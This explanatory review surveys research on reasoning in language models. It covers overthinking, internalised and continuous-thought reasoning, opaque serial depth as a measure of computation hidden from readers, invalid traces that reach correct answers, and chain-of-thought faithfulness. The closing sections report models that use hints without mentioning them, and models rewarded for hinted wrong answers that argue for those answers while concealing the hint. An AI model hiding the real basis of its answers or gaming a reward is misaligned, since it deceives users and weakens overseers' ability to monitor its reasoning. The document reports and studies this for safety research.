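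According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models left to themselves tend to write too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones. On trivial questions, their output can be tens or hundreds of times as long as that of models without reasoning training, for a marginal gain. Some have resumed thinking even after researchers gave them the correct answer. An earlier survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes models that often reason even when told to go straight to the answer.

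Longer reasoning can waste tokens without changing the answer, or it can make the answer wrong. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls the first verbose overthinking and the second harmful overthinking, and argues that making models more efficient doesn't fix the second. For example, a model might correctly work out 9 and then check it four times. The checks waste tokens if it still answers 9, but if the fourth leads it to answer 10, shorter reasoning would have used fewer tokens and given the right answer.

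In many experiments, accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues (2025) with demonstrating this inverted U. Models also reason longer on hard questions, so a good test varies the length of the reasoning on the same questions.

### Adding "Wait" until the answers get worse

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Does Thinking More always Help?* They used three smaller models from the same R1-Distill series, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Whenever a model was about to end its thinking, the program blocked the ending and added "Wait" to make the model continue.

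The 1.5-billion-parameter model normally wrote 385 tokens of reasoning on a GSM8K problem and got 82.2% right. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% when the added "Waits" stretched the average to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. On MATH-500, the same model scored 83.2% at its normal length, improved by about 1.5 points with moderate extension, and then fell to 78.3% at 16,109 tokens. Accuracy rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer for all three models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME.

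This doesn't conflict with the steady rise in accuracy that Carlon and colleagues saw when they let Qwen3-14B reason for longer before stopping it. They stopped the model before it would have stopped on its own, whereas Ghosal and colleagues mostly made models continue past that point. Together, the two experiments suggest that cutting reasoning short lowers accuracy and that forcing it to continue can lower accuracy too. The loss from longer reasoning may be smaller in bigger models, which Ghosal and colleagues didn't test, or when a model continues on its own.

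Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early improvement is largely an illusion. They think that extra thinking makes the model's answers more scattered, and that scatter alone can first raise and then lower the average score. Their illustration treats answers as points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with a variance of s², the reward follows another bell curve with a variance of r², and the centres of the two curves are a distance d apart. The average reward is then:

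average reward = 1/√(2π(r² + s²)) × exp(−d²/(2(r² + s²)))

Suppose d is 2 and r² is 1. If the model always gives the same answer, s² is 0 and the average reward is 0.054. If s² rises to 3, more answers land near the target and the reward more than doubles, to 0.121. If s² rises to 24, the answers are so spread out that most miss, and the reward drops to 0.074. The average answer is equally far from the target in all three cases. If it were exactly on the target, with d equal to 0, any increase in s² would lower the reward.

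To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 at the normal length to 2.79 at 6,136 tokens, which fits the fall in accuracy well.

Scatter is a weaker explanation of the early rise. The model already got 82.2% of GSM8K right, so scatter should only hurt accuracy on most questions. The 5-point gain is easier to explain if the first few "Waits" made the model find some real mistakes. The experiment doesn't rule out that better reasoning produced the additional correct answers.

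The practical advice is better supported than the theory. Ghosal and colleagues used the same number of tokens for many separate attempts, instead of one longer line of reasoning, and took the most common answer. With 16,000 tokens, enough for about 40 attempts of normal length, this voting raised the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K by 10.1 points, whereas adding "Wait" lowered it by 11.8. Voting works only when the correct answer is the most common one, so it suits problems that a model usually gets right.

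### Thinking about letters

On some tasks, turning on a model's thinking mode can make its answers worse, even when the model isn't forced to think for longer. The loss that *SyntaxBench* found in Qwen3.6-27B came from palindromes, words that read the same in both directions. Half of the paper's 800 test strings were palindromes.

Thinking raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt contained no examples, but lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt contained four. With four examples, the two modes mostly agreed, but the model classified 55 strings correctly only without thinking and 2 only with it. Nearly all of the drop came from real palindromes, of which the model recognised 90.75% without thinking and 77.25% with it. It correctly rejected almost all non-palindromes in both modes.

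The researchers suggest that when the model has nearly mastered a task, reasoning adds more opportunities for error than useful information. They didn't test this directly, and it doesn't explain why thinking helped when the prompt had no examples. Switching the mode can also change the prompt format and the allowed length, so reasoning may not be the only difference.

Tasks on letters are hard for language models because they receive tokens rather than letters. Gemma4-31B receives "undeclared" as three tokens, "unde", "cl" and "ared", and it counted 11 letters instead of 10. When models counted the letters in English words without thinking, their accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With thinking, it fell from 100% to 75%. Thinking probably helped with the longer words, but some models ran in only one mode, so the two groups of models aren't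 identical.

Thinking made no useful difference on the hardest task, copying the text between two numbered character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. With four examples, the best result was 6.75%, from GPT-OSS-20B with thinking on. The researchers recommend using an ordinary program instead, which can do this in one line.

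## Multiplication learned with the written steps gradually removed

Models usually do worse at mathematics when they can't write out their working, but a model can learn to do without it. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained a small model to multiply with all the working written out, then deleted the working a few tokens at a time during training. By the end, the model wrote only the answer and got 99% of its nine-digit by nine-digit multiplications right. It had internalised the steps, meaning that its network did the intermediate computation without writing it. How much reasoning a model can internalise depends partly on how much computation it can do between one token and the next.

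### Sixty layers, or 60 layers 200 times

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so a model with 60 layers can do at most 60 layers' worth of sequential operations in a single pass. Within a layer, the network does a huge number of calculations at the same time, and a mechanism called attention lets each position in the text draw on every earlier position. But a layer can use only what the layers below it computed for those earlier positions. A longer question therefore gives the network more to process in parallel without allowing more than 60 layers' worth of sequential operations.

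A written token gets around this limit because the model produces it after the last layer and feeds it back into the first, so it passes through another 60 layers. Over a reply of 200 tokens, a chain of operations could run through as many as 60 × 200 = 12,000 layers. Real replies use far fewer, since many tokens only keep the sentences grammatical.

Some problems don't need a long chain of steps. You can add 1,000 numbers in ten rounds, rather than 999 additions in a row, by adding them in pairs, then adding the 500 results in pairs, and so on. Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. If you square a number again and again, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by some large prime, each squaring needs the result of the one before.

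### How much the steps add in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer can compute as questions get longer, depending on how many steps it may write. If a question has n tokens, the results are as follows:

- With no steps, a transformer can solve only problems that suit a circuit with a fixed number of levels. This probably rules out finding whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets.
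- With a number of steps that grows like the logarithm of n (about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens), it gains little and probably still can't solve the route problem.
- With a number of steps proportional to n, it can imitate any machine that reads symbols one by one and keeps track of which of a fixed number of states it is in.
- With a number of steps that grows like a power of n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual definition of a tractable problem.

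"Probably" means the claim depends on conjectures in complexity theory that most specialists accept. The proofs also allow the network's numerical precision to grow slowly with the length of the text. The positive results assume an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard design. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a large model could hardly generate as many steps as the last case requires.

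*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits for every number, which is closer to real hardware. Without written steps, such a transformer can't tell whether a long enough row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. With T steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can, if its internal states get slightly larger as the input grows.

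In the proof, the transformer writes the output of one gate per token. To work out "B and not A" when A is 0 and B is 1, it first writes 1 for "not A", then reads that 1 together with B and writes 1 for the whole expression. The theorem allows a different network for each length of question, so it doesn't guarantee that one network works at every length.

These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right weights, which training may never find. Written steps might also help simply because they give a model more to learn from. Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to follow five objects through a series of shuffles. Some had to predict the order after each shuffle but couldn't read their earlier results, and their accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing. Those that could read their earlier results learned the task, so the benefit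 here came from using the steps and not just from training on them.

### Deleting the working

Multiplication turned out differently. To find 38 × 47 by hand, you multiply 38 by 7 to get 266, multiply 38 by 40 to get 1520, and add the two to get 1786. Deng and colleagues had their model write all numbers backwards, units first, because people carry in that order. They then gradually deleted the working, starting from the left. The table applies their method to this example.

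| Tokens deleted | Working the model still writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 6 2 + 0 2 5 1 | 6 8 7 1 |
| 4 | 0 2 5 1 | 6 8 7 1 |
| 6 | 5 1 | 6 8 7 1 |
| 8 | None | 6 8 7 1 |

After four deletions, the model no longer writes 266 but still has to add it to 1520 to get the right answer. Training rewards it for finding some way to do that inside the network. Deng and colleagues deleted eight tokens with each pass through 808,000 training problems. A nine-digit multiplication has 246 tokens of working, so deleting them all took about 31 passes.

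They used GPT-2 Small, an old model with 117 million parameters and only 12 layers. The table shows its accuracy when both factors had the same number of digits.

| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All working written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Working gradually deleted | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

At nine digits, the model with internalised steps was 11 times as fast as the one that wrote them. The final two models both print only an answer, so the large difference in their accuracy comes entirely from their training data.

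The method was fragile. Training on seven-digit problems failed when 16 tokens were deleted per pass instead of eight, and also when tokens were deleted from the right. Two nine-digit runs differed only in their random starting point, but just one learned the task. At 11 digits, the model never learned to multiply without written steps, but with some of the steps deleted it still got over 70% of problems right, four times as fast as when it wrote them all.

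### What the network learned to do

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, repeated the four-digit experiment with a much smaller network, which was easier to study. They trained the two-layer network from scratch on 80,800 problems. It got every test problem right when they gradually removed the written steps during training, but only about 1% right when they trained it on answers alone. A 12-layer network trained on answers alone did no better.

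A network that prints the answer from the units upwards can work one column at a time. For 38 × 47, the columns are:

- Units: 8 × 7 = 56, so it writes 6 and carries 5.
- Tens: 3 × 7 + 8 × 4 = 53, plus the carried 5 makes 58, so it writes 8 and carries 5.
- Hundreds: 3 × 4 = 12, plus the carried 5 makes 17, so it writes 7 and carries 1.
- Thousands: it writes the carried 1.

Bai and colleagues found signs of this procedure in the successful network. Its first layer picked out pairs of digits, one from each number, and stored information about their product at various positions in the text. When the network produced an answer digit, the second layer retrieved the products for that column. The researchers could also use a simple formula to estimate each column's total, such as the 58 above, from the network's internal state. The same formula worked much less well on the network trained only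 on answers.

The deleted steps worked row by row, through the partial products 266 and 1520, but the network seems to have worked column by column, so it apparently didn't just carry out the same steps internally. Someone who knew exactly which steps a model was trained on could therefore still be wrong about how it reaches its answers.

The network trained only on answers quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third lowest. It never learned the four middle digits, which depend on the most digit-by-digit products. It got about 81% of individual digits right, but an answer is wrong if any digit is wrong. Bai and colleagues then gave a two-layer network one extra task during training, predicting each column's total, and it reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written working.

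That result shows that two layers are enough for four-digit multiplication, and that ordinary training failed to find the solution. As further evidence, Deng and colleagues cite another team that taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits by training it on a mix of short and long problems. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to how researchers lay out the problem, because writing the digits in a single line puts those that belong together far apart. A network of 321 parameters that repeats a local operation can do the task when the digit products are arranged in a grid.

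None of this conflicts with the theorems. As Li and colleagues note, a circuit with a fixed number of levels can multiply numbers of any length if it has gates that take a majority vote. Most of the work in multiplication can be done in parallel, even though people do it one step at a time. The network also gets a separate pass for each digit of the answer, up to 18 for two nine-digit numbers. Success at multiplication is therefore weak evidence that a model could internalise a problem like repeated squaring, where each step needs the result of the previous one.

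### From multiplication to word problems

Deng and colleagues also tried their method on GSM8K, where each problem needs a different sequence of operations. The last column of the table shows how much of the gain from written steps remained after the model stopped writing them.

| Model | Answers only | Steps gradually deleted | Steps written out | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
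| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |

Mistral 7B scored 51%, higher than the 44% GPT-4 scored without steps at the time. But every model lost a good part of the gain, and Phi-3 lost nearly all of it. The larger models kept less of the gain than the smaller ones, although four models are too few to call this a trend.

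The steps were also very short, with a median of 24 tokens per test problem, while reasoning models often write thousands. At eight tokens per pass, deleting a 20,000-token trace would take 2,500 passes through the training data. Deng and colleagues list the cost of training on long traces as a limitation.

Nine-digit multiplication therefore shows that a small network can absorb one fixed procedure after practising it on hundreds of thousands of examples, but not that a network can absorb the varied and much longer reasoning that a model writes on new problems. Deng and colleagues argue that models with many more layers than GPT-2 Small might manage harder tasks. Large models do a lot without written steps, as Qwen4-Max's forced answers to MATH-500 problems showed, but writing the steps still made that model much more accurate.

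### Passing on internal states instead of words

Internalised steps have to fit into the passes that produce the answer. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps the extra passes but drops the words. It is called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". At the end of each pass, a transformer holds a long list of numbers that it normally converts into a token. Coconut skips the conversion and feeds the list, called a continuous thought, straight back in as the next input.

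Words discard a lot of information because each token is a single choice from the vocabulary, while a list of numbers can hold several possibilities at once. Hao and colleagues saw signs of this in logic puzzles about invented categories, where the model had to find a chain of statements leading from one category to another. In one puzzle, they interrupted the model after its first continuous thought and made it continue in words. It gave the most likely next category a probability of only 33%. When interrupted after the second thought, it gave 87% to a category on a different branch. A model that wrote in words would have had to choose one branch at the first step.

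They trained GPT-2 in stages, as Deng and colleagues did, but replaced each deleted step with one or two continuous thoughts. ProntoQA and ProsQA are sets of logic puzzles, and ProsQA has more chains of inference that don't lead to the answer.

| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Deng's gradual deletion | 30.0% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
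| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages, without the thoughts | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Coconut's thoughts, without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

Most of Coconut's improvement over written steps on ProsQA must have come from its staged training. In Hao and colleagues' own comparisons, the same training without any continuous thoughts scored 95.5%, and Deng's method, which also has none, scored slightly higher than Coconut. These scores cast doubt on Hao and colleagues' explanation, which credits Coconut's result to its ability to explore several branches at once.

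The continuous thoughts mattered more on GSM8K, where leaving them out lowered the score by 12.5 points. Putting a fixed, meaningless token in their place recovered only 2.5 of those points, so the numbers passed from one step to the next helped the model. Coconut still scored 8.8 points below written steps on these problems.

Coconut ends up reasoning without words, but it also had to learn from written solutions. When Hao and colleagues trained it only on questions and answers from the beginning, it did no better than a model without any thoughts, and on ProntoQA it did far worse.

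### Whether continuous thoughts follow the steps

A model with six continuous thoughts might use each one for a step of the calculation, or it might use them differently. Liang and Pan (2026) investigated this in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* using CODI, a method related to Coconut. Coconut replaces written steps in stages, while CODI trains the model to match the internal states it has at certain points when it writes out its steps (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026).

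Liang and Pan trained a three-layer network on a task with known intermediate values. The network starts with the first number in a list. At each step, it multiplies its current value by the next number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. For the list 6, 9, 4, it gets 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and then 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

With lists of three numbers, the network did compute the middle value, the 5 in this example, and the researchers could read it from all six continuous thoughts. To test whether the network used it, they changed the second number in the list, which spoiled the answer, and then copied in internal states from a correct run. Copying the first thought repaired about 80% of the answers, and copying the second about 70%. Copying the later thoughts repaired none, although those thoughts also contained the 5. Reading a value inside a network therefore doesn't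 show that the answer depends on it.

The network handled the last number in the list differently, passing it directly to the position where it gave its answer and combining it there with the middle value.

Liang and Pan could still find both intermediate values in tasks with three steps, but with four or more steps they could reliably find only the last one or two, even in tasks with 31 steps. Giving the network up to 20 continuous thoughts didn't change this.

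Using remainders after division by 50 lets a network skip the early steps. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders, which removes most of the information about the earlier value. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and also remove information. A network can therefore often get the answer from the last few numbers and partial information about what came before. When the researchers divided by 41 instead, which is prime, no multiplier removed any information. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the intermediate values disappeared from the continuous thoughts.

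They found the same contrast in a second task, where they could directly control how much information each step destroyed. Both tasks are artificial and the network is tiny, so larger models might use their continuous thoughts better. But the results show that a model can give a correct answer after several continuous thoughts without having gone through the steps.

### Loops, and a measure of unwritten computation

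A model can also gain depth by running the same layers more than once before it writes a token, a design called a looped transformer. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) points out that this separates the depth of the computation from the number of parameters. A model that runs its 60 layers four times gets a chain of 240 layers from the same weights. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that a looped transformer can in theory imitate written reasoning, using one loop for each step. OpenAI may have used this design in GPT-6 Astra, but *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treats this as a rumour.

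Loops and continuous thoughts both let a model do more reasoning that nobody can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much more, called opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest chain of operations a model can perform between two points where a person could read what it is doing. In an ordinary transformer, those points are the tokens.

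The measure counts operations that take at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer multiplies and applies a simple function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds in two rounds and applies the function, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds in two rounds, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

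The calculated depth of Google's Gemma 3 models is at most 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The true depths could be lower, because someone might find a shorter way to do the same computation. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the larger model's limit, but producing 200 unreadable thoughts in a row would raise it to about 2.3 million. If the model could also store unreadable notes and build on them in later conversations, its depth would have no fixed limit.

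In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offer a rule for deciding what counts as readable, which developers can apply before they train a model. Under this rule, a model's text counts as readable if the model first learned to write from human material and still uses ordinary tokens. Reinforcement learning might later turn that text into gibberish, but the model's opaque serial depth would stay the same.

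Redwood Research gives a rough formula for the depth of an ordinary transformer, layers × (4 × log₂(width) + log₂(text length) + 17), where width is how many numbers the network holds for each token. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running its layers four times would raise this to 20,640. Redwood found no openly available model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown so slowly that doubling it would normally take years.

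The measure can overstate depth. Redwood attributes its high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in the definition, which counts long chains of very small calculations. The measure also describes what a design allows, not what a model has learned to do. By Redwood's count, Deng's method does not increase a model's depth, because training adds no layers. GPT-2 Small's design always allowed it to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing the working, but it had to be trained to do so. A low depth therefore makes very long hidden calculations unlikely, but a model may still do a good deal of shorter reasoning that never appears in its text. For this reason, Sheffield and colleagues want developers to publish the figure alongside direct tests of how much people can learn from a model's written reasoning.

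## Correct answers after invalid steps

A model can write out wrong steps and still give the right answer, as Wei and colleagues found with LaMDA in 2022. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (September 2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues used a program to check each step in thousands of written reasoning traces. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace, meaning that at least one step was wrong or didn't follow from what came before.

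### Problems a program can check

The problems came from iGSM, a generator of artificial school mathematics that Tian Ye and colleagues built to study how models learn to reason. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. Another sentence, about walruses, is irrelevant. All results are remainders after division by 23, so the solution runs:

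- Ilea per manatee: 18.
- Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
- Salivary glands per manatee: 21.
- Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16.
- Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14.

The generator records which quantities each result depends on, so the checking program can confirm that a trace uses only quantities it has already defined, that each step uses the right ones, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question. A step that added ilea to manatees instead of to salivary glands would fail, even though the numbers of manatees and salivary glands are both 21.

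Puduppully and colleagues trained a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters on about 51 million of these problems. None needed more than 15 operations, and every training trace was valid. They then tested the model on 4,096 problems at each of several difficulty levels.

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
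| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. In 352 of them, the program couldn't parse the trace, for example because the model wrote a capital U after defining only a small u. None failed on arithmetic. In 384, just over half, the program found the mistake only when it compared the trace with the problem. In one case, the problem set a stork's thalamus count at 7 more than an owl's organs, but the model added 7 to the owl's cells. The answer was still right because the owl's organ and cell counts were both 0.

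Coincidences like this explain most of the correct answers that followed a step with the wrong inputs. Of 377 such cases, the wrong quantity led to the same value in 234, and the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero in 119. Because iGSM has only 23 possible values and many zeros, mistakes that would spoil the answer to most ordinary problems can leave an iGSM answer correct. The 31.6% is therefore weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

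The model was also weaker than the original. It got 39.7% of the 23-operation problems right with a valid trace, while Ye and colleagues reported 76.8% for theirs. Doubling the training raised its score only to 41.3%. A better model might produce fewer invalid traces.

Even on the hardest problems, valid traces were still more likely to lead to the right answer. By the paper's counts, 94% of them did, compared with 32% of the invalid ones. A valid trace can end in a wrong answer because the program doesn't check how a step combines its inputs. As problems got harder, a right answer became weaker evidence that the steps were valid.

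Puduppully and colleagues caution that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the network. They didn't measure whether the traces reflected the computation that produced the answers, and they warn against extrapolating directly from small models to the strongest ones.

### Tidy solutions and planning

Ye and colleagues' models computed only the quantities a question needed, which the researchers took as evidence of planning. But the training traces also contained only those quantities. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that included calculations for every quantity in the problem, only 40.2% of its own traces on 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary model.

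They also kept a problem's text and changed its question. In the manatee problem, the new question could ask for the number of salivary glands, which makes the last two steps unnecessary. The ordinary model sometimes still worked towards the original question. At 20 operations, the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. The model mostly adjusted to the new question, but some of what looked like planning was a tendency to work towards the usual end point.

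### Training on scrambled steps

In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the beginning of every training trace. At the 30% setting, this shuffles the tokens in the first two of the manatee solution's five sentences and leaves the last three intact. The third sentence still sets the number of salivary glands equal to the number of manatees, but the definition of that number is now scattered among the shuffled tokens. The table shows the accuracy of models trained this way, of one trained on traces from unrelated problems, and of one trained on answers alone.

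| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Completely scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

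The models learned to reproduce the scrambling, so none of their traces passed the check. But the model with 10% scrambling did as well as the one with intact traces, and at 15 operations the model with 30% scrambling was three times as accurate as the one that wrote no steps. A trace can therefore help a model a great deal without being valid. However, most of the text in those traces was still a proper solution, so the result doesn't show that the steps' content is unimportant.

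The model trained on other problems' traces answered 82% of the easier set correctly while writing about things that weren't in the question. That score is less impressive than it seems, because the model with no trace did better and most of those problems were short enough to solve without written steps. On problems with 20 or more operations, the model trained on other problems' traces did about as well as a program that always answers zero.

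### Wrong steps with right answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar test with pretrained models and questions about short texts. Kambhampati worked on both studies. In one question, the model has to use a list of facts to find who else employed a man while he worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. A correct training trace gives the relation between the two periods ("during") and the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace gives the wrong relation and an irrelevant fact but is still followed by the correct answer.

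The table shows accuracy on CoTemp QA, the set that this question comes from.

| Model | Trained on answers only | Trained on correct traces | Trained on incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |

The two small models did better with incorrect traces, while the larger model did better with correct ones. On two other sets of questions, correct traces gave better results in three of four comparisons. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that models learn the structure of the traces rather than their meaning.

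A simpler explanation is that these questions can mostly be answered without written steps. On CoTemp QA, all three models did better when trained on answers alone than when trained on correct traces. If the steps contribute nothing, making them wrong does little harm. In iGSM, where long problems do require the steps, scrambling 30% of them cut accuracy sharply.

Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate four kinds of trace, 25 for each kind. DeepSeek-R1's long traces scored 3.31 out of 5 for how well they explained the model's conclusion, compared with 4.53 for summaries of them and 4.86 for the short correct traces. R1's traces were also the most mentally demanding to read, scoring 4.65 against 2.31 for the short ones. Yet training on R1's traces produced the most accurate model in all but one case.

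Text that is good for training a model can therefore be unpleasant for people to read. But the ratings don't show that people value correctness, because the correct traces were also much shorter and nobody rated short incorrect ones. The ratings also measure how much people felt they understood, which may differ from how well they can then solve a problem.

### Whether content or length does the work

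If invalid steps can help, the extra tokens may matter more than their content. Researchers test this by replacing the steps with filler tokens, such as dots. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that dots did not help their models, and later tests found no benefit for Claude 2 or GPT-3.5.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a model could learn to use dots placed before its answer. They trained a model with 34 million parameters to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. With the dots, the model reached 100% accuracy on a version of the task that it couldn't solve without them.

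Each dot gives the network another position where it can compute, for instance by adding one pair of items. But a dot doesn't carry a result back to the first layer as a written subtotal does, so dots allow more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of them. The training also had to include worked solutions whose steps could all run in parallel. Solutions in which some steps depended on others, as in most human reasoning, didn't teach the model to use the dots.

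By 2026 some large models could benefit from filler without that training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave models a few examples with filler between question and answer, then tested them on new questions. With filler, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet helped about equally.

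The network was computing at those positions. When Brauer and colleagues replaced its internal states at the dots with states from a similar system of equations, the answer changed 35% of the time. They also recovered intermediate values from the states with 82% to 94% accuracy, using another language model to interpret the readings. Someone with access to a model's internals can therefore sometimes recover a calculation that does not appear in the text.

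*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) provides the evidence that the content of the steps matters. Wang and Reid sampled many solutions to the same problem from each of 25 models, then paired short solutions with ones that followed the same plan but were at least 1.5 times as long. On MATH-500, the longer solutions from 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate on average. Longer solutions were 1.9 points more accurate for a group of models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Where longer solutions did better, the extra text tended to check results. Restating or elaborating a step made no difference.

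In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid padded concise solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Across six models, the padding changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points. Accuracy was 2 to 25 points higher with real reasoning of similar length than with the padding.

These findings are compatible. Brauer and colleagues added filler where models had written no steps, so even a little extra computation could help, while Wang and Reid added it to solutions that already contained the steps. When a model reasons in words, most of the benefit seems to come from the content, but Wang and Reid don't rule out some benefit from the extra computation.

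### Valid traces and faithful ones

None of this settles whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually led the model to its answer. A trace can be valid or faithful without being both.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) describes a case where a model explained its answer with a valid method that didn't match how it had computed the answer. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn, adding the digits and carrying the 1. Inside the network, the researchers found a different process, which included something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60.

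Conversely, suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose two shorter sides are 5 and 12. It wrongly calculates the third side as 16, adds 5 + 12 + 16 and answers 33. The trace is invalid, since the third side is 13, but it may be faithful, because the 16 did lead to the 33.

Barez and colleagues describe a similar case that fails on both counts. The model wrote that the third side was 16, then used 13 in the next step without comment and got the right perimeter. The correction must have come from some computation that the trace left out. (They count a trace as faithful only if its steps are also correct, which is stricter than the definition here.)

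### Hints that models don't mention

A program can check whether steps are valid when it has the correct steps to compare them with, but nobody has a full record of what led a large model to its answer. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers got around this by adding an influence whose effect they could test. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If the hint changed the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention the hint.

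Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. When a hint came with a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting hints to save space.

In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. When one model was asked which of four things increases cancer risk and given a hint pointing to fish, it argued at length that fish was the answer.

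Anthropic notes that the questions were easy enough to answer without written steps. On harder problems, a model may have to put more of its real reasoning into the text. Anthropic trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming to encourage this. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

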